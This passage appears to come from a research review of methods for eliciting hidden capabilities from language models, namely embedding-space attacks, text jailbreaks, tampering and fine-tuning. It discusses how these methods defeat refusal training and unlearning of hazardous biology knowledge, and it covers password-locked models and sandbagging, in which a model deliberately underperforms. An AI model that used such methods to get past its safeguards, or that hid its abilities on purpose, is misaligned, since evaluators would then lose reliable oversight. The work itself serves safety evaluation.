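| 1,024 | not run | not run | 0.995 |

Repetition is close, since four vectors are enough to bring the loss almost to zero. Chess is remote, and adding vectors keeps helping up to about 512. Its distance depends on the threshold T, and is 16 vectors at T = 1.5 and 512 at T = 1.0.

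Despite those gains, the chess moves were poor and often illegal. Nordby suggests that the model can't really play, but has some machinery that a long prompt can use to reproduce surface features, such as move notation. The vectors could also have supplied some of those features. Fort found that one vector could make the same 70-million-weight model output 24 randomly chosen tokens. If this scaled linearly, 512 vectors could control about 12,000 tokens, more than enough to supply notation and popular openings. A falling loss with hundreds of vectors is therefore weak evidence that a model has a hidden ability.

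Distances measured in vectors are also hard to compare across models. A single vector reduced the loss on one-token repetition to 1.81 in the 70-million-weight model and to 0.16 in a 410-million-weight one. Nordby attributes the difference to the larger model being more capable, which is probably part of the explanation. But Fort found that one vector can also control nearly three times as many tokens in the larger model. Measuring distance in bits would make the comparison easier.

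All of these numbers come from tiny models and mostly unfinished training runs. In the pathfinding task, 64 vectors did worse than 16 on both of the larger models, although extra vectors should never hurt a perfect optimiser. Incomplete training makes a behaviour look farther away than it is, so showing that a dangerous capability is far away takes much better optimisation than showing that it is close. No one has yet established that conditional distance predicts how hard a capability is to reach by text in a large model.

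### Controls for supplied information

Critics of unlearning often report that a little probing recovers the removed knowledge. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that some of these tests add substantial new information to the model and so re-teach the knowledge they are meant to detect. They also find that many tests rely on spurious correlations, and conclude that current evaluations may overstate or understate how well unlearning works. One of their two recommendations is "minimal information injection", which means that a test should add as little information to the model as possible. The risk of re-teaching is most obvious when a tester fine-tunes the model on the forgotten subject, but it applies equally when a tester optimises vectors on the answers.

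The easiest precaution is to keep the answer out of the target, as in the Harry Potter and TOFU experiments. This works less well for multiple-choice tests, where the tester usually has to optimise on the correct letters. The tester should then try the vectors on new questions, as Che and colleagues did in their biology test. Their attack was optimised on 64 questions, whose correct letters contain at most 128 bits, however many bits the vectors could hold.

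Without this separation, using one set of vectors for many questions is not enough to tell a revealed capability from a supplied one. By Fort's rule, a vector that can determine 128 tokens for one request can determine only two tokens each for 64 requests, though this is an extrapolation, since Fort tested at most eight at a time. Two tokens are far too few to supply a recipe, but more than enough to supply a single-letter answer.

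Even on unseen questions, the vectors may be using a general pattern learned from the training questions. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used prefixes to test language models for information about grammar and similar features of text. As a control, it ran the same procedure on a GPT-2 model with random weights. Accuracy was far above chance but only slightly better than always giving the most common answer, apparently because the prefix had learned which answer that was. A biology test has the same weakness, so the right comparison is the best score achievable without any knowledge of biology, such as the score from always choosing the longest option.

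The tester can measure that baseline more directly by running the identical attack on a model that never learned the material and subtracting the gain. Suppose an attack raises an unlearned model's score from 25% to 45%, and that of a model that has never seen the subject from 25% to 40%. Only five of the 20 points are then evidence of surviving knowledge. Nordby used a similar control when trying to undo chat training with a soft prompt. With 64 vectors, the chat model's loss on ordinary web text fell by 0.041. The loss of the original model, which had no chat training to undo, fell by 0.025, because the vectors also taught both models about the new text. Only the remaining 0.016 can be credited to undoing the chat training.

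A model with random weights is a poor control here because it may be worse than a trained model at using the vectors. Kuratov and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-1B could reproduce 512 tokens from one vector, while the older Pythia-1.4B could reproduce only 160, although their vectors are the same size. The control should therefore resemble the tested model in everything except its knowledge of the subject being tested. Such a model is expensive to train, but O'Brien and colleagues produced something close to one for biology by filtering hazardous text out of the training data.

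If no such model exists, a tester can compare the amount of information in the vectors with the amount in the output. If correct output contains far more bits than the vectors could have carried, it must have come largely from the model. The tester should count the output's bits using a model that is fluent but lacks knowledge of the subject, so that grammar and common phrases add almost nothing to the count. For short answers, the comparison is only useful if the tester also uses fewer vectors or lets the optimiser change only some of the numbers in them. Fort found that changing only an eighth of the numbers in a vector cuts the number of tokens it can control about eightfold.

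A restricted search does not cover long text prompts, so an evaluator needs to run an unrestricted attack first to look for the worst case. If that attack succeeds, the evaluator then needs to run a restricted one to find out whether the model or the attacker supplied the answer.

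## Do embedding attacks predict attacks by text?

An embedding-space attack could be useful even if it only predicted the results of text attacks. If models that are easy to attack with optimised vectors also tend to be easy to attack with text, an evaluator could attack a new model with vectors and forecast how well it would resist prompts nobody has tried yet. Such forecasts require evidence from many models, but not the containment argument or a perfect optimiser. Most of the evidence comes from the 2025 study by Che and colleagues.

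### Sixty-five versions of one model

Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to suppress Llama-3-8B-Instruct's knowledge of dual-use biology. They saved eight evenly spaced checkpoints from each training run, which gave them 64 models at different stages of unlearning, and added one model that another group had published. They then ran five text attacks and six tampering attacks on the 65 models and recorded how many points each attack added to the WMDP-Bio score.

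The text attacks are GCG, BEAST, PAIR, AutoPrompt (which, like GCG, uses gradients to choose tokens) and a short handwritten introduction to the questions. The tampering attacks are an embedding-space attack, a latent-space attack (which perturbs activations at the fifth layer), pruning (which deletes the 15% of weights that seem to matter least) and three kinds of fine-tuning. Benign fine-tuning uses Wikipedia text. The two adversarial kinds use biology text; one trains all the weights and the other trains only a small LoRA adapter.

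The text attacks stand in for attacks that don't exist yet, on the grounds that none of the unlearning methods was trained against the ones tested. But new attacks may differ more from the old ones than GCG does from AutoPrompt. Each attack also had to work on every question, so PAIR, which normally rewrites the whole request, could only add a fixed suffix. A real user could adapt the prompt to each question.

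The table gives WMDP-Bio scores for the checkpoint from each method that best combined forgetting with general usefulness:

| Method | What the training does | Before attack (%) | Best text attack (%) | Best tampering attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| GradDiff | Raises the loss on hazardous text relative to ordinary text | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| RMU | Disturbs activations on hazardous text (a later version of CUT) | 26 | 34 | 57 |
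| RMU + LAT | Does the same while an attack perturbs the activations | 32 | 39 | 64 |
| RepNoise | Makes activations on hazardous text resemble noise | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| ELM | Imitates a model that lacks the knowledge | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| RR | Applies circuit breakers to hazardous text | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| TAR | Trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks | 28 | 29 | 36 |
| PB&J | Removes directions in the activations that hazardous text relies on | 31 | 32 | 64 |

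The text attacks achieved little, which makes their success hard to predict. For five of the eight unlearning methods, the best text attack added only one or two points. With about 1,200 questions, a score near 30% has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points, and picking the best of five attacks favours lucky results. Any correlation may therefore depend heavily on the three methods with larger gains (RMU, RMU + LAT and ELM), unless the other checkpoints behaved differently. The unlearned models' scores after text attacks are also all below the 46% that O'Brien and colleagues got by always choosing the longest option, so some of the gains may reflect better guessing rather than recovered knowledge of biology.

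### Predicting and overestimating

A tampering attack can help to forecast text attacks in two ways. Its gains may rise and fall with theirs, which makes it a good predictor, or its gains may nearly always be larger, which makes it a conservative estimate. An attack can do either without the other, as these invented gains (in points) on four models show:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Correlation with text |
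|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best text attack | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 | – |
| Attack A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 1.00 |
| Attack B | 40 | 35 | 42 | 38 | 0.06 |

Attack A always scores half as high as the best text attack, so an evaluator who knows this can double its score to predict the text result exactly. Attack B always scores higher than the best text attack, but its scores don't show which models are more vulnerable to text attacks. Neither attack gives an upper bound, because a pattern across four models doesn't rule out an exception in the next one.

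Che and colleagues measured both properties. They weighted each model in the correlations by an unlearning score:

score = (biology points lost − general points lost) / (biology points the original model had above guessing).

The RR model lost 44 points on biology and about 1 point on general performance. The original model was 45 points above guessing, so RR scores (44 − 1) / 45, or 0.96. TAR lost 42 points on biology but also 38 on general performance, so it scores only 0.09. The weighting reduces the influence of models that can barely write and of early checkpoints, which have lost so little on biology that no attack can recover much.

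OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the study, reproduces the main figures from Che and colleagues' plots:

| Tampering attack | Correlation with text attacks | Matched or beat text attacks | Average strength relative to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding-space | 0.58 | 54% | 0.99× |
| Latent-space | 0.66 | 72% | 2.94× |
| Pruning | 0.87 | 20% | 0.17× |
| Benign fine-tuning | 0.84 | 51% | 1.72× |
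| Better of two adversarial fine-tuning attacks | −0.16 | 98% | 8.12× |

The third column is probably the share of models on which each attack did at least as well as the best text attack, although the summary describes it as the share of text attacks beaten. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of 65 models, which matches its 98%. The embedding-space attack's 54% would then be 35 of 65.

The embedding-space attack is a mediocre predictor on both measures. Its correlation of 0.58 means a linear forecast explains about a third of the variation in text attacks' success (0.58² ≈ 0.34). Pruning and benign fine-tuning predict much better, although neither trains the model on hazardous biology. This may be because text attacks recover only knowledge that the unlearning suppressed very lightly, which mild damage to the weights can also reveal.

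The 54% is more damaging to the bounding argument, which requires the attack's best result, F, to be at least as high as the best result of any text, T. On about 30 of the 65 models, at least one of just five text attacks did better than the embedding-space attack, so F was below T. F may also be below T on the other 35, because an untried prompt could have beaten the attack.

This result is consistent with the mathematics, because the embedding attack had a distance limit and changed only the line that introduces the questions, so its search excluded most possible text inputs. Text attacks could add tokens elsewhere, and BEAST inserted its tokens between each question and the answer options. An embedding attack with more vectors and no distance limit might have beaten the text attacks on many more models, but the study didn't include one.

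Che and colleagues justify tampering attacks by analogy with engineering, where a building must withstand several times its expected load. The analogy suits adversarial fine-tuning, which was about eight times as strong as text attacks on average and can change the weights that suppress the knowledge. But their embedding-space attack was no stronger than the text attacks on average, so it didn't provide the intended safety margin.

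Even fine-tuning gives only a conservative estimate. If the 65 models were independent samples, one exception would be compatible with a true exception rate of about 7%, but they aren't independent, because most are successive checkpoints from the same eight training runs. The original model, which isn't one of the 65, is another exception, because the best text attack raised its score to 75% and the best tampering attack raised it to 71%.

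The lack of independence also affects the correlations. Che and colleagues report *p*-values close to zero but warn that these are only a visual guide. If each of the eight unlearning methods counted as one observation, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The correlations for pruning and benign fine-tuning would exceed that threshold, but the embedding-space attack's 0.58 would not.

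### Do the attacks exploit the same weaknesses?

A known attack is more likely to predict an unknown one if different attacks exploit the same few weaknesses. Che and colleagues tested this by applying principal component analysis to a table of the gains, with one row per model and one column per attack. The method looks for a few underlying patterns that can reproduce most of the table. Three of these patterns explained 89% of the variation across the 11 attacks, and Che and colleagues infer that the attacks exploit models through related mechanisms.

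The 89% is weaker evidence for text attacks than it seems. The analysis used gains in raw points, and adversarial fine-tuning often added 30 or 40 points where text attacks added one or two. Patterns in fine-tuning can therefore explain most of the variation even if text attacks behave quite differently. The first component does separate the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks from everything else.

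In pairwise comparisons, the text attacks correlated strongly with each other, at 0.78 to 0.97, while tampering attacks generally correlated more weakly with text attacks and with one another. An evaluator who wants to predict the results of a typical text attack would therefore learn more from running another text attack than from running a tampering attack. When Che and colleagues fitted regressions to predict each text attack, adding tampering attacks didn't consistently improve the predictions.

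Tampering attacks helped more with predicting the worst case, the largest gain that any text attack achieved on a model. The forecast was a weighted sum of the gains from a few known attacks:

predicted worst gain = *b₀* + *b₁x₁* + *b₂x₂* + *b₃x₃* + *b₄x₄*.

The researchers chose the weights *b* using all but one of the unlearning methods, then tested the forecast on models from the remaining one. With four text attacks as predictors, the best correlation between forecast and result was 0.77. When the four could include tampering attacks, it was 0.83. (The main text gives these figures as correlations, while an appendix reports an improvement of 0.05 to 0.1 in R², the share of variation explained. The two are compatible.)

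Part of this improvement may come from having more combinations to choose from. Both figures describe the best set of predictors, and the second search included every set from the first, so it could hardly do worse. Five text attacks form only five sets of four, but adding six tampering attacks raises the number to 330, and the best of 330 sets will tend to look better by chance than the best of five. However, Che and colleagues argue that their test understates the value of tampering attacks. The two most effective text attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, have a correlation of 0.88, which makes either one easy to predict from the other, but a new attack might resemble neither.

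The embedding-space attack contributed to some of the best forecasts. The set of three predictors with the smallest typical error combined it with BEAST and PAIR. But the five best sets had nearly identical errors, about 4.5 to 4.7 points if the paper's units are what they seem to be. These errors are large compared with most of the text gains in the first table, so the forecasts may be good at separating very vulnerable models from the rest but poor at finer distinctions.

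### A secret attack and a different biology test

The study also included a proprietary text attack from the UK AI Security Institute. This attack was much closer to unforeseen, because only the co-authors affiliated with the institute knew it. The team ran it with the same data and procedure as the other attacks, then checked whether the tampering results still predicted its outcome.

All the correlations weakened, and only those for pruning and benign fine-tuning remained clear. The embedding-space attack therefore lost most of its predictive value in the most realistic test. Adversarial fine-tuning matched or beat the secret attack on 60 of the 65 models, compared with 64 for the published attacks. The five exceptions are 8% of the models, a rate that is tolerable in a screening test but high for an evaluator who needs to rule out a catastrophic capability.

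The institute also had its own test of dual-use biology. Models with higher WMDP-Bio scores tended to do better on it (correlation 0.64), so the researchers subtracted what the WMDP-Bio score alone would predict and checked whether success at tampering on WMDP-Bio could predict the remainder. Again, the correlations were weak for everything except pruning and benign fine-tuning. Che and colleagues conclude that tampering attacks can be informative about new attacks but not necessarily about new tasks. This is a serious limitation because evaluators care about WMDP-Bio only as a substitute for real misuse.

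### Nine models trained to refuse

Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on refusal, using nine existing versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the StrongREJECT grader. Eight had some form of refusal training, including circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. The ninth was fine-tuned to comply with any request.

The tampering attacks showed no clear correlation with the standard text attacks. However, with nine models, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test would probably have missed even one as strong as the 0.58 from the biology experiments. Three components explained 96% of the variation, which is not very surprising because nine models allow at most eight components. Fine-tuning matched or beat the best text attack on eight of the nine models, all except the one that already complied with everything.

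The tampering attacks also correlated well with Cascade, a proprietary attack from Haize Labs, although again on only nine models. Cascade works over several turns of conversation, whereas all the other attacks used a single message. The tampering attacks generally didn't exceed it, so even fine-tuning may give a less conservative estimate for a skilled user who can hold a conversation than it did for a single fixed prompt.

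### Stronger attacks can be worse predictors

On refusal, removing the distance limit would probably make the embedding-space attack useless for predicting whether text attacks will succeed, because unlimited attacks succeed on nearly every request, however well the model resists text attacks.

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) encountered this problem when comparing defences on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. Unrestricted embedding-space attacks almost always succeeded against every defence. The researchers therefore let the attacker change only some of the numbers in each vector, and varied that share to adjust the attack's strength. In one setting for the larger model, the attacker controlled 112 of the 3,584 numbers. The researchers also imposed a threshold thousands of times smaller than nearly all the differences between tokens' coordinates.

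A restricted attack can distinguish between models, but its search no longer includes other text prompts, so the containment argument doesn't apply to it. An evaluator who wants both an upper bound and a prediction of text attacks may need to run two attacks. Another option is to record how strong an attack must be before a model fails, or how low the loss falls, since both can vary among models that all eventually fail. Xhonneux and colleagues used losses when they compared continuous attacks with GCG. Che and colleagues' biology results suggest that any such measure needs testing against text attacks that weren't used to design it.

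In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk about the study he co-led, Casper (2025) similarly suggests using pruning as a numerical proxy for a model's vulnerability to unknown text attacks, and fine-tuning for a conservative estimate. He recommends both even for closed models. He gives no special role to the embedding-space attack, which did not come first in either comparison.

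### The missing replications

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on larger models or outside the Llama-3-8B family, and Che and colleagues acknowledge that other models may behave differently. Later projects have mostly studied tampering as a threat in itself. *TamperBench* (2026), for example, collects tampering attacks and defences in one framework and measures how harmful and how capable a model is after an attack.

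Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) cover more kinds of model in *TamperTest*, with eleven from the Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma families. They fine-tune each one on hazardous material and repeatedly multiply its error rate on WMDP-Bio by its average score on general tests. A high result means the model stays useful without giving many correct answers about hazardous biology. They use only fine-tuning attacks, so their results can't show whether embedding-space attacks predict text attacks.

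Their results give a reason for caution about extrapolating from one small model, because resistance to tampering didn't rise or fall consistently with size. Among the Qwen3 models, the score was 0.277 with 0.6 billion weights, 0.334 with 1.7 billion and 0.284 with 4 billion. Some of this variation may be noise, since each test used only 100 questions. But if even fine-tuning results show no clear trend between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, there is little reason to assume that a correlation of 0.58 measured at 8 billion would hold for a model many times larger.

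## Comparison with fine-tuning

In the biology experiments of Che and colleagues, fine-tuning matched or beat the best text attack on 64 of 65 models, far more often than the embedding-space attack did. Fine-tuning and embedding-space attacks both require access to the weights, so an evaluator with that access needs a reason to adjust the inputs instead of the weights. If the question is what someone who holds the weights could make the model do, there is a simple argument for adjusting the weights, because any soft prompt can be turned into a change to them.

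### Writing a soft prompt into the weights

A model's weights include a table of embeddings with one row per token. Many vocabularies contain tokens that never occur in ordinary text. Someone with the weights can overwrite the rows of these unused tokens with the vectors of a soft prompt, then put the tokens in a prompt. The rest of the model receives the same vectors as in an embedding-space attack, so it computes the same output.

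The toy model answers a question about bread with probability sigmoid(*e₁* + 2·*e₂* − 3), and two steps of the attack led to the vector (1, 2), which no one could type. Suppose the model also has a fourth token, D, that nobody uses. If the tester writes (1, 2) into D's row of the embedding table, typing D gets an answer with probability 0.88, and tokens A, B and C work as before. Fine-tuning can make this change, but it can also change the rest of the model. For example, if it raises the −3 to 0, typing the ordinary token B gets an answer with probability 0.88.

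(Some models use the same table to choose their output tokens, so the new row also changes how likely the model is to write D. The tester can block D from the output.)

Let R be the highest harm score that anyone could reach by changing the weights. With T for the best text prompt and S for the best input vectors,

T ≤ S ≤ R.

Going from S to R requires one unused row per vector, but someone with the weights can always add rows. An embedding-space attack therefore can't give an upper bound on what that person can do. Even a perfect attack would find only S, and R may be much higher. For example, Petrov and colleagues fine-tuned a small transformer to sort in descending order, which no prefix could make it do.

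R is not very useful by itself, though, because it is high for almost any large model. With enough data and computing power, someone could train a capability even into a model that started with random weights. A more practical measure is which capabilities someone could train into the model with limited data and computing power.

The inequality also compares the best possible results, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular fine-tuning run will beat a particular soft prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning would never produce the trick with token D, because a token that is absent from the training text has no effect on the loss as an input, so its row in the embedding table receives no useful gradient. LoRA usually doesn't update the embedding table at all. The two most direct empirical comparisons disagree about which method works better in practice.

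### Two comparisons with opposite results

In their preprint, Schwinn and colleagues compared embedding-space attacks with fine-tuning on Llama 2. They optimised a universal attack on 130 of their 520 harmful requests, and separately fine-tuned the model with QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA. They tested both on the other 390 requests. Fine-tuning succeeded on 88.8% of them after 50 steps. The embedding-space attack reached that rate after 30 steps and 93.6% after 90. It also used less memory, apparently a quarter as much, although the preprint's wording could mean a quarter less.

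*TamperBench* covers far more models, and its results suggest the opposite. It tests nine attacks on 21 models with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. Eight of the attacks are kinds of fine-tuning, two of them on harmless text. The ninth is the improved embedding-space attack that Schwinn and Geisler had used to defeat the circuit-breaker defence on every request.

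The most effective attack was a form of jailbreak-tuning, in which the attacker fine-tunes on harmful examples that also contain a jailbreak. It had the highest StrongREJECT score on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 with all weights trained and 0.81 with LoRA. The researchers describe the embedding-space attack's effect on models with 7 to 8 billion weights as comparatively mild, but give no average for it in the text.

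| | Schwinn and colleagues | *TamperBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 2 | 21 models |
| Examples for fine-tuning | 100 | 1,350 |
| Fine-tuning set-ups tried | One reported | 40 per model and attack |
| Embedding-space attack | Universal | One fixed set-up, probably individual |
| What counts as success | No refusal phrase | StrongREJECT score |
| Limit on lost general ability | None | 10% |
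| Stronger method | Embedding-space attack | Fine-tuning |

Each study gave better conditions to the method that won. Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned on 100 examples from a different collection of conversations, but optimised the attack on requests from the same collection as the test. They also had the attacked model continue from the agreeable opening, and don't say whether they did the same for the fine-tuned model.

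The attack's advantage also depended on when it stopped. With the same split of the requests, its success rate at the last step was 89.7% for one vector but only 66.9% for 20. An evaluator who used 20 vectors and ran the optimiser to the end would have concluded that fine-tuning was clearly better.

*TamperBench* tuned the settings of its fine-tuning attacks but not those of its embedding-space attack. The abstract mentions a search over settings for every combination of model and attack, but an appendix explains that the embedding-space attack didn't get one because each run took seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning run. The researchers instead used the settings that Schwinn and Geisler had recommended. The 40 trials of a single fine-tuning method therefore took roughly five times as much computation as the one embedding-space run.

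Taking the best of 40 trials can raise the score a lot. If the trials were independent and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, the best would on average be about 0.2 above the mean. Keeping the best model is a fair way to imitate a determined attacker, who would do the same. But the comparison is skewed if the other method is a single untuned attack, especially because *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* reports that soft prompts can be sensitive to their settings and may need different ones for each task and prompt length.

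More data probably helped fine-tuning as well. *TamperBench* reports a side experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in which the best score rose from about 0.63 to about 0.7 when the number of harmful examples was raised from 64 to 3,000.

### Keyword counts, graded scores and lost ability

The difference in scoring could explain much of the conflict even if both experiments were well tuned. Checking for refusal phrases gives full credit to nonsense, which embedding-space attacks sometimes produce, whereas StrongREJECT gives credit only for specific and convincing answers.

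Counting only the best of several responses widens the gap. Suppose an attack produces 20 responses to each request, and five score 0.9 while the rest score 0. If one good response is enough, the attack succeeds on 100% of requests, but its average score is 0.225. Schwinn and Geisler's perfect success rate can therefore occur alongside a modest average score in *TamperBench*. Scores also depend on the grader. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average score under malicious attacks was 0.85 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 0.76 with a smaller model trained for grading.

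There is some evidence against the scoring explanation. Schwinn and colleagues also ran a toxicity classifier, which rated the attacked model's responses as significantly more toxic than the fine-tuned model's. But the classifier mainly detected explicit language and often missed subtler harm, so a rude but useless answer could score higher than a polite but dangerous one.

The limit on lost ability can't explain why fine-tuning did better in *TamperBench*. The researchers discarded any trial in which the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by more than 10% of its original value, which can only have lowered the best fine-tuning scores. Schwinn and colleagues set no such limit, and adding one could only have reduced the fine-tuning result they reported.

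Fine-tuning is probably the stronger attack when the attacker has good examples and can make several attempts. Che and colleagues found the same on biology questions, though their embedding-space attack had a distance limit. It is unclear how much stronger fine-tuning is, because no study has compared the two methods using the same requests, grader and computing budget.

### Which method is cheaper?

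The two studies also seem to disagree about cost, but they are probably measuring different things. Fine-tuning has a single cost, *c*, after which the model can answer any number of requests. An individual embedding-space attack has to pay a smaller cost, *a*, for every request. It is therefore cheaper only if the number of requests is below

*q* = *c* / *a*.

If the *TamperBench* researchers optimised separately for all 313 StrongREJECT requests, and this took seven to eight times as long as fine-tuning, then *q* is around 40. The embedding-space attack would then save time for an evaluator with ten questions but not for one with a thousand. Schwinn and colleagues compared fine-tuning with a universal attack, which also needs to be optimised only once, however many questions there are.

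Both methods require data as well as computation. The embedding-space attack on refusal needs only a request and the opening words of a compliant reply, so the tester doesn't have to obtain or store harmful answers. Harmful fine-tuning usually needs a set of such answers, and for a subject like virology, few people can write good ones or should be collecting them.

### Password-locked models

To compare methods of capability elicitation properly, an evaluator needs a model whose hidden capabilities are already known. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models by training them to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. For an ordinary problem *x*, the model learns

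- from *x* alone, to imitate a weak model's answer;
- from password + *x* + password, to give a strong model's answer.

In the programming task, for instance, a Deepseek model with 7 billion weights learned to imitate the poor code of a model with 1 billion when the prompt lacked the password. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The training data also paired many wrong passwords with weak answers, so that the model would respond only to the right one. The researchers then tried to recover the strong performance by fine-tuning without the password, and used the score with the password as the ceiling.

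A single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, while MMLU took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a complete solution is more informative than a multiple-choice letter, and harder to memorise. Each letter contains at most two bits, so hundreds of them may carry less information than one page of code.

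Fine-tuning on one area of mathematics also recovered performance in the others, often even when each area had its own password. One solution to a programming exercise couldn't teach a model to program, so if one or two examples greatly improved a model with an unknown history, that would be good evidence of a hidden capability.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers trained the locked model on answers from an older 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it did better than its teacher but often stayed well below the ceiling, however many examples they used. This is a concern for developers who test a new model before release by fine-tuning it on an older model's answers.

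If nobody can write a good answer but someone can recognise one, the alternative is reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues ran 50 rounds, each time fine-tuning the model on the best 64 of its 640 attempts. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in critiques of faulty code, provided the locked model's ordinary answers were good enough to start from.

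Reinforcement learning slowed down or failed when the model's starting answers were too poor, because it can only strengthen good answers that the model happens to give. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of being correct, the chance of seeing even one correct answer in fifty rounds of 640 attempts (32,000 in total) is about 3%. For this reason, reinforcement learning did badly on mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one. It also couldn't unlock a model that had learned to output random tokens.

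### The missing test of embedding-space attacks

Greenblatt and colleagues did not try an embedding-space attack, and no later study appears to have run both methods on password-locked models. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) uses two such models, one locked on competition mathematics and one on WMDP, but tests them with random noise. (Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability.)

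Password-locked models would be an unusually good test of whether the optimiser finds the best vectors. With most models, nobody knows S, the score the best vectors would reach, so a failed attack could mean either that no vectors work or that the optimiser missed them. The password of a locked model is ordinary text, so its embeddings are among the vectors that a wide enough search can use. S is therefore at least as high as the score with the password, and if the attack scores lower than that, the optimiser has failed to find the best vectors. This holds only if the tester places vectors both before and after the problem, where the password goes, and uses at least as many vectors as the password has tokens.

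The attack would need a different target from the one that works on refusal, because a password-locked model attempts the problem and gets it wrong. Making it begin with "Sure, here is the answer" would achieve little. The tester would have to optimise the vectors on correct solutions, as in prompt tuning, and would then need the same demonstrations as someone who fine-tunes. Reinforcement learning could also train a soft prompt in principle, but it would again depend on the model sometimes giving a good answer.

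*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* provides the closest evidence. Nordby tried to undo chat training with 64 vectors, which removed about two-thirds of the difference in loss between the chat model and the original. The chat model kept some of its habits and was still much more likely than the original to start a dialogue. Nordby didn't compare this with fine-tuning, and a better optimiser might have removed the rest of the difference.

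Unlocking password-locked models with embedding-space attacks would be less informative than failing to unlock them, because the locks are fairly fragile. On two of the four main tasks, even fine-tuning on the weak model's answers slightly improved the locked model. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small transformers with the lock from the start, instead of adding it to a finished model, unlocking them took two to four times as many examples.

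Naturally hidden capabilities may be harder still to recover. A password-locked model has just been trained on the strong behaviour and only needs to learn to use it without the password, while a capability picked up from a few pre-training documents may be much less accessible. Greenblatt and colleagues also made no special effort to protect their models against jailbreaks, and consider the models a poor test of prompt-based methods. An embedding-space attack might unlock these models easily and still fail on a capability hidden in another way.

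### What can go wrong with each method

Fine-tuning can teach a model the capability the evaluator meant to measure. The risk is small with one demonstration and large with thousands of pages of virology, so the evaluator needs the same controls for supplied information as with a soft prompt. If the question is what someone with the weights could make the model do, teaching isn't necessarily an error, since a malicious user could do it too. The evaluator then has to ask whether such a user could obtain the same material, and whether someone who had it would still need the model.

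Fine-tuning can also damage the model. When *TamperBench* removed the limit on how much ability the model could lose, the fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B that scored highest on StrongREJECT got only 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. The grader found its answers to harmful requests specific and convincing, but a model that has lost most of its knowledge is unlikely to be much help. The same damage could make scores on a capability test too low.

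A failed fine-tuning run can be as misleading as a failed embedding-space attack. *TamperBench* tested a defence called Booster on Qwen3-8B against a weakened attack, with few training steps and mostly harmless data. Booster appeared to work very well, cutting the score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every version of Booster tested. *TamperBench* also cites a review which found that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, while in other researchers' tests the best defences resisted only several hundred.

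Some defences specifically target fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues mention self-destructing models, which developers train to resist harmful fine-tuning. An embedding-space attack doesn't change the weights, so it may avoid such a defence entirely. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* similarly argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test, because users who run a model themselves can alter its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources. A soft prompt may therefore succeed in practice where fine-tuning fails, even though some change to the weights would always work as well.

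Unlike fine-tuning, embedding-space attacks leave the model intact, but the optimiser may do badly or may push the model into an answer it would not otherwise give. When Schwinn and colleagues asked an attacked model for the name of the three-headed dog in Harry Potter, it gave an emoji, then different emojis for the dogs in the second and third books, and finally "Fluffy". A keyword count accepts this as a correct answer. The response is reasonable evidence that the name was still somewhere in the model, but poor evidence that a user could rely on the model for facts about the books.

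### Choosing a method

An evaluator of an open-weight model should usually try fine-tuning first, because a malicious user could do the same and it is probably the stronger attack. An embedding-space attack is also useful if the model has a defence against fine-tuning, or if the evaluator has only a few requests and no harmful examples to train on.

A successful embedding-space attack is more relevant than successful fine-tuning to whether a user could elicit a capability through text, because the attack leaves the model's weights unchanged. It still doesn't prove that any text would work. Failed fine-tuning can be more reassuring than a failed embedding-space attack. If a well-tuned run with good demonstrations can't produce the capability, a user is unlikely to produce it by typing.

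The choice of method also depends on what the evaluator has. Fine-tuning is the obvious choice for an evaluator with a few expert answers. If the evaluator can only check answers, reinforcement learning may work as long as the model sometimes succeeds. Reinforcement learning also suits models that reason at length, because it doesn't need a gradient to pass back through the reasoning tokens. An outside evaluator of a closed model may be able to fine-tune it through the company's own service, but hardly any company lets outsiders feed vectors into its models.

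When an evaluator runs both methods and only one succeeds, the disagreement can help to locate the problem. If fine-tuning succeeds and the embedding-space attack fails, fine-tuning may have taught the capability, the original weights may prevent any input from eliciting it, or the attack's optimiser may have got stuck. Repeating the fine-tuning with far fewer examples makes the first explanation easier to judge. If the embedding-space attack succeeds and fine-tuning fails, the evaluator should read the responses to check whether the vectors merely forced an answer, then try fine-tuning again with other settings.

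## What the results mean for releasing open weights

A company that serves a model through its own interface has safeguards besides refusal training. It can screen prompts and responses, ban accounts, and change the model when someone finds a new jailbreak. Publishing the weights removes nearly all of these options. The developer can include filters in the download, but anyone who runs the model can leave them out. Users can also retrain the model, and the developer can't recall copies or make anyone install a safer version.

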